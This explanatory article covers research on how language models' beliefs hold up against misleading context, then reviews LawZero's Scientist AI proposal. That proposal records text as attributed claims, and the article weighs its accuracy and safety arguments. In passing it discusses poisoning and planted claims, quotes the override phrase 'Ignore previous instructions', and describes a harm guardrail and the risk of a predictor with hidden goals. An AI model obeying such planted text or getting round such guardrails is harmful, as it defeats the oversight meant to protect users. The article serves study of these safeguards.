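A model's confidence when it answers alone may not predict what it will say after reading something misleading. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts, a consistency that researchers often treat as a sign of confidence. With misleading context added, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on him.

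Xu and colleagues suggest that a belief is sturdier when the model also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 questions, they collected about eight "neighbour" questions on average, such as others about Viana's career. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

NCB = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p*₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and the other terms are its shares for the *m* neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right but answers two neighbours correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. A single neighbour that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

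To test the measure, the researchers used only main questions that each model always answered correctly. They exposed the model to misleading remarks from another agent, then compared the 35% of questions with the highest NCB scores to the 35% with the lowest. Some remarks stated the wrong answer, while others gave true but irrelevant facts about the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton.

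| Model | Drop in accuracy, high NCB | Drop in accuracy, low NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Asking the neighbouring questions therefore gives information that repeating the main question doesn't. Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle. But calculating NCB requires the right answers to the main question and all its neighbours, so it can't be used directly on a question whose answer nobody knows.

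A model should abandon an answer when a good source corrects it, but all the misleading context in these tests pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored everything it read would have done perfectly. To decide whether to switch from Viana to Palis, it would help to know what supported Viana and whether the other agents had checked independently, and neither 30 identical answers nor a high NCB score provides that information.

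### Why calibration doesn't supply provenance

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with a standard, and in pretraining that standard is the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. In the example where 35.5% of the documents date a bridge to 1932, a model that gives 1932 a probability of 35.5% is perfectly calibrated to its training text, whether or not the date is right. RLCR instead measures calibration against an answer key, which is closer to the truth, but the result is only as accurate as the key.

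A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated against the truth without showing what its beliefs rest on. Suppose each of many bridges has two equally likely dates, and a guidebook and two newspapers each seem to be right 70% of the time, independently of one another. A model could reach 70% confidence in a date in any of the three ways below. Someone later discovers that the guidebook's author picked dates at random.

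| Evidence about the date | Confidence before the discovery | Correct confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The guidebook supports it | 70% | 50% |
| One newspaper supports it | 70% | 70% |
| Two newspapers support it and the guidebook contradicts it | 70% | 84% |

The discovery should lower the model's confidence in the first date, leave its confidence in the second unchanged and raise its confidence in the third. If the model stored only "70%" for each date, that number isn't enough to determine which change to make. Searching for the dates again might help, but the provenance would then come from the new documents rather than from the model's confidence.

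A calibration test could easily miss this failure, because calibration is a property of a group of answers, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within the group. If the three cases are equally common and the model always gives 70% as its confidence, it will be right 68% of the time and look almost perfectly calibrated. Correcting all three confidence levels would improve its average Brier score only from about 0.22 to 0.20.

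The analysis that an RLCR model writes before stating its confidence can mention missing or conflicting evidence. It does not reliably fill the gap, however, because the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence. The training does not penalize a model for crediting the newspaper with a date it took from the guidebook, as long as its confidence is right.

The same reward could still help train models to use source information. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from the HotpotQA examples, so the model could earn a higher reward by lowering its confidence when evidence was missing. Researchers could instead keep the paragraphs and change each source's track record, or announce partway through an example that one source had invented its claims. The reward would then favour a model that revised the right beliefs by the right amount. Learn2Discern found that models rarely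 do this when they see only an outlet's name. To train the model to identify which source changed its confidence, researchers would need to score that explanation separately, for instance by removing the named source and checking whether the model's confidence changes as it should.

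## Scientist AI and the separation of facts from claims

Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires knowing which answers are correct, and for most of what people write, such as old newspapers, forum posts and company reports, there is no record of which statements were true. Scientist AI, a proposal from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, would treat the truth of each statement as an unknown for the system to infer. Its training data would record who said what, and the system would learn by explaining why they said it. It must always consider the statement's being true as one possible explanation.

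The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he described a "truthification pipeline" for preparing the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presented the formal version, renamed this step "epistemic contextualization" and set out conditions under which the system would be accurate and safe. So far, the case for the design rests on arguments rather than experiments.

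### Two kinds of record

The pipeline marks each record as one of two kinds. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proved statement. A communication act records that somebody said or wrote something, with the source, venue and date. Most text goes into the second category, where the record that somebody made a claim is true even if the claim is false.

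The examples below come from Bengio and colleagues and from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

| Text | What the pipeline records | What the system has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F | The measured value, as a fact | Nothing about the value itself |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Whether it is true, and why the authors wrote it |
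| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said this | What he prefers |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said this | Why he said it |

The system also uses factual syntax for hypotheses, which are latent variables because nobody has observed whether they are true. A user can ask for the probability that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and get an answer such as 0.05. Asking instead how likely somebody is to write that it will rain would produce a prediction about what people write, which is roughly what an ordinary language model provides.

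The line between the two categories is less clear than the table suggests. Bengio said even claims in scientific papers should count as communication acts. Yet the 2026 paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are conclusions that people drew from many measurements. The category matters because the system treats factual observations as certain, so later evidence could not correct one that the pipeline had recorded wrongly.

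### The predictor and the explainer

The central component, the predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability. Training aims to bring this number close to the posterior,

P(*y* | *x*, *D*),

where *D* is the whole contextualized dataset. To calculate the posterior exactly, one would start with a broad range of possible causal accounts of the world, give each a starting probability, and revise these probabilities with Bayes' rule for every record. Shorter accounts start out more probable. If each extra bit halves the starting probability, an account that is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. Nobody could carry out this calculation, so the network approximates it.

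A second component, the explainer, proposes other statements that bear on the question. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose the steps of a proof. The predictor judges how likely these statements are, and the system averages its answers over several sampled sets of them:

Q(*y* | *x*) ≈ average of Q(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and *z* is one set of proposed statements with their truth values filled in. The explainer can make bad suggestions without doing much harm, because the predictor evaluates them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI* (2026), compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that nobody trusts.

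Whenever a record shows somebody asserting X, the explainer must propose X itself as a possible cause of the assertion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The network has to assign a probability to the Earth being flat, while also considering other causes, such as the person belonging to a group that believes it. Without this rule, the network could learn to predict what people say without estimating whether they are right.

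The rule is the main difference between this design and adding a disclaimer to training documents. Models trained on documents that open with a disclaimer often still treat the claims in them as true, perhaps because nothing the models have to predict depends on whether those claims are true. In Scientist AI, the estimated truth of a claim would help predict who asserts it.

### Two newspapers and a scan

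Suppose the *Herald* reports that a bridge is cracked and the *Courier* reports that it is sound. Beforehand, a crack is as likely as not. Each paper is either careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. From earlier records, the system gives the *Herald* an 80% chance of being careful and the *Courier* a 40% chance. The *Herald* is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82, and the *Courier* with probability 0.66. The odds of a crack are

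(0.82 × 0.34) / (0.18 × 0.66) = 2.3 to 1,

or 70%. One of the papers must be wrong, so the system now trusts both a little less.

An engineer then scans the bridge with a device that detects 95% of cracks and gives a false alarm on 5% of uncracked bridges. It detects nothing, which divides the odds of a crack by 19.

| | Before the reports | After the reports | After the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is cracked | 50% | 70% | 11% |
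| The *Herald* is careful | 80% | 75% | 49% |
| The *Courier* is careful | 40% | 25% | 50% |

The scan should also change what the system believes about other subjects. If the papers disagree about a different yes-or-no question, the probability that the *Herald* is right is 72% before the scan and 50% after it. Software that estimates truth and reliability together can make similar adjustments. However, a measurement from outside the dispute can establish which side is right, which agreement between sources can't do by itself.

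When a scan of a bridge finds no crack, the pipeline should record "the scan detected nothing". If it recorded "the bridge is not cracked" as a fact, the probability of a crack would drop to zero, and a better scan the next day could not raise it.

The example relies on two things that the design leaves open. The explainer is only required to include the latent variable "the bridge is cracked," so it would have to generate "the *Herald* is careful" on its own. Bengio and colleagues expect the metadata to let the system weight sources by reliability, but they don't require the system to keep a reliability estimate for each one.

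The training objective must also make the predictor assign a 70% probability to a crack, and no more. The two reports are 2.3 times as likely if the bridge is cracked as if it is sound, so a network trained only to make the reports as probable as possible would end up assigning 100%. The paper requires an objective that only the posterior minimizes, but it doesn't give a formula for one.

### Copies and planted claims

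Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim. They argue that a contextualized system would only learn more about the people who make the claim.

This is plausible for the flat Earth, which much other evidence contradicts. A false claim that no measurement contradicts is a harder case. Suppose ten websites, each right 60% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If the system treats them as independent, it will give that answer a probability of 98%. Now suppose it starts with a probability of only 1% that a single author, also right 60% of the time, wrote all ten websites. Ten independent websites would rarely all agree, so the probability of a single author rises to 62%, and the probability that the answer is right falls to 74%.

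The design can therefore discount copies, even undeclared ones, in the same calculation that estimates the truth, but only if the explainer proposes that they have a common author. The requirements don't ensure that it will.

Contextualization also changes how the system treats instructions hidden in text. The system records "Ignore previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote. This partly protects against planted falsehoods too, since a planted page is only evidence that someone made the claim. An attacker could still corrupt the pipeline or forge the metadata. When an audience member asked Bengio about poisoning after his talk, he replied that developers would have to secure the pipeline and make sure that text attributed to a web page came from that page.

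### The case for accuracy

The accuracy argument by Bengio and colleagues has four steps:

1. Every correctly contextualized record is true, so the posterior is a well-defined target.
2. Facts about the world explain many records at once, so training favors them over imitating what people say.
3. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior.
4. Confident mistakes therefore become rare.

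The second step depends on compression. A single fact about a chemical compound can help explain a laboratory report, a textbook passage, a safety warning and translations of all three. A system that represented only people's habits of speech would need a separate explanation for each. People's beliefs also usually have causes in the world, so representing those causes should make it easier to predict what people say.

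For the last step, the paper defines a confident mistake by comparing the predictor's probability for a statement with the posterior probability. With a margin of 10%, for example, the predictor makes a confident mistake if its probability is above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. If the two probabilities are within five points of each other on nearly all the questions that users ask, such mistakes nearly disappear. The proof is short because it assumes that training will bring the predictor this close to the posterior on those questions, which is the difficult part. Even then, the predictor could be overconfident on rare questions.

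The argument also needs several other assumptions:

- At least one of the causal accounts that the system can consider is correct.
- The data reveal more and more about that account as they grow, and nobody has selected them to steer the system.
- Facts about the world play a central part in the accounts that best explain the data.
- Statements in factual syntax keep their ordinary meaning.

The first assumption is relatively modest, because the accounts can be programs of any length. Bengio and colleagues support the last two with informal arguments and want them tested in any concrete version of the system.

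An accurate predictor in this sense can still be wrong about the world. The paper calls an answer "honest" if it depends only on the prior, the data and the kinds of account the system can consider, and not on the answer's effects. In the bridge example, 70% was the honest answer before the scan, although the bridge was probably sound.

Few useful questions have certain answers, so the proposal must handle claims that evidence can't settle, such as predictions of harm. For these, Bengio suggests asking about the probability itself. The statement that the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95% is either true or false, although working out which may take a lot of computation.

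### The safety argument

The safety argument concerns whether training could produce a predictor with hidden goals. LawZero plans to add a guardrail that withholds the predictor's answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. They expect this to require many coordinated underestimates of risk. They group predictors by how far they are from the posterior and prove that, at any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous one is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They expect R to be tiny. If a harm required 10,000 wrong judgments and each had an independent 1% chance, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰,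 though the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The bound's usefulness depends on these two expectations, since the theorem assumes that a finite C exists and nobody can calculate C or R directly. Sampling untrained networks would help little, because almost none of them predict well enough to belong to the groups where training should end. The bound also uses the posterior's estimate of danger, so it doesn't cover hazards that aren't evident from the data. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor.

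### Claims with no settled answer

A statement such as "torture is wrong" causes a problem for a system built on true and false, because some philosophers think it has a truth value and others think it expresses an attitude. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pipeline can remain neutral, because both camps agree on whether a given person made the statement. The researchers promise accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and do not promise that the system will find moral truth.

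This works for storing the data but not entirely for training on them. The explainer must include X whenever somebody asserts X, so the pipeline has to classify whether a sentence asserts anything. It treats "Red is the best color" as a preference and would not evaluate whether the sentence is true. Treating "torture is wrong" or "this tax is unfair" as either an assertion or a preference means taking a side in the dispute the system was supposed to avoid. A user could still ask whether an action breaks a particular stated rule.

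### Subjects with few measurements

In many subjects people care about, such as psychology, history and what other people want, almost all the data are communication acts, so the predictor would get little direct training in judging facts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the mandatory latent variables provide this training, because the predictor has to estimate the truth of each claim to explain who made it. They also expect what it learns about factual statements in subjects with measurements to carry over to subjects without them, as language lets people apply familiar words to new cases.

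The mandatory variable makes the predictor give an answer without adding evidence for it. Suppose two groups of medieval chroniclers contradict each other about a royal murder. Assuming that the first group is truthful may explain the texts exactly as well as assuming that the second is. The posterior then depends on the prior, and a well-calibrated system should give a probability near 0.5.

A source's accuracy on one subject can help the system judge its claims about another. For example, astronomers can compute the dates of past eclipses, and the pipeline would store those dates as facts. A chronicler who dated eclipses correctly would gain some credibility on other matters. But the same chronicler may still lie about a king, so the system would also have to infer how far reliability on one subject extends to another.

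### Whether "true" could come to mean "widely believed"

Training can reward a network for using a variable named "X is true" even if that variable doesn't represent whether X is true. It might instead come to represent whether most people believe X, which is an excellent predictor of who will assert X. Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning when he was asked after his talk which part of the plan might be hardest. He has arguments that it won't happen but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

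Bengio and colleagues mainly reply that a variable's meaning depends on everything it helps to explain. "The bridge is cracked" has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, scan results and the consequences of a crack, as well as what newspapers write. If the variable had a hidden second meaning, the system's account of the world would be longer and would fit some of this evidence worse, so the training objective should penalize it.

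It is unclear how large this penalty would be. "Most people believe X" is a simple meaning that applies the same way to every subject, so it would add little length. It would fit the data worse than the intended meaning mainly where popular belief conflicts with measurements or their consequences, and measurements are only a small part of the data. The paper also recommends that the system express uncertainty or decline to answer when a variable's meaning is poorly anchored, but a predictor might not be able to detect that its variables had drifted.

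Researchers would have to design tests that distinguish a predictor of what is true from a predictor of what people believe. If 95% of widely held beliefs are true, a predictor that reports what people believe will be right 95% of the time on a random sample of them, so it will appear to predict the truth. Researchers should test with popular misconceptions that measurements have refuted, and keep those measurements out of the test questions. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing answers to "X" and "somebody claims X", and checking whether answers stay consistent under paraphrase, translation and contradiction. The comparison would expose a predictor that treats the two forms alike, but a predictor that consistently reports popular opinion could still pass the consistency checks. In the talk, Bengio suggests checking that the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation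 of them. This check has a similar weakness, because ordinary models learn from people who hold those opinions.

### Knowledge the system can't put into words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in 2021. A developer can train a model to answer questions whose answers people can check, but this doesn't ensure that the model will report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

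Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by expressing its latent variables as ordinary sentences that a user can ask about directly. When the system averages over the explainer's statements, changing their probabilities can change the answer, whereas a chatbot may write its explanation after it has chosen an answer. The design also lets the predictor answer directly, which removes this advantage. The explanation also need not name the training records that made its statements about the world seem likely.

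Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in its sentences. Bengio argues that a system can be safe without expressing all the knowledge it contains. With enough data and computation, he says, its confident statements would be trustworthy, but an answer of "unknown" could mean either that the knowledge is missing or that it is present but not expressed. A guardrail can handle both cases by blocking any action unless the predictor is confident that the risk is low.

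In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". Refusing under uncertainty does little harm here. It would do more harm if a doctor needed an estimate during an emergency, and the paper says that situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

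### Learning causes without acting

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique of an earlier paper on the project, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can deduce the right causal model from data without either taking actions or making assumptions about causes. For example, if coffee drinkers have more heart attacks, coffee may be harmful, or tired people may be more likely both to drink coffee and to have heart attacks. A system that can't experiment would therefore be a weaker scientist than one that can.

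A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example, that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The 2026 design includes the first assumption. Its data can also include experiments that other people ran, and a record of a randomized trial is evidence about causes no matter who ran it. The predictor still couldn't choose the next experiment. Bengio and colleagues would leave that to people or to separate, auditable software that queries the predictor.

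The post also argues that training on human writing produces a model that can play malicious characters. Contextualization is meant to prevent this by presenting threats and lies to the system as events to explain rather than text to continue. But the predictor would still have to model how a malicious person writes, because it also has to predict communication acts. The protection depends on asking it factual questions rather than what such a person would do.

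### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements". They state what its output must look like but give no algorithm for turning a web page into records. Such an algorithm would have to identify the speaker, separate quotations from the author's own claims, and decide what counts as a measurement. Feldman and colleagues' automatic annotations showed that similar tasks are still error-prone. Naming the wrong speaker would mislead the system about one source, while recording a false statement as fact would mislead it about everything connected to that statement. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking for suspicious observations and giving more cautious answers where errors could be dangerous.

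The amount of work would also be large. If there were one claim in every 50 tokens, a training set of 6 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, would contain 120 billion claims, and each would need a record and an estimate of its truth. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect the cost to differ much from that of current models, since the networks and most of the training methods would be the same, but no published trial has tested this.

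The design also calls for training a model from scratch, because a pretrained language model has already learned from text in which claims and facts look alike. A proper test is therefore expensive. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could still provide evidence about the approach. A disappointing result would be hard to interpret, though, because the earlier training could have caused it.

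LawZero hasn't reported an experiment on contextualization. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the team proposes experiments to test them. The experimental study described in LawZero's *Research* instead tests whether language models can detect artificial disturbances in their own internal activity.

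LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The first use would be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions could cause harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed that the plan is to begin with a "scrappy" version, and said the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it because it wouldn't meet all the conditions.
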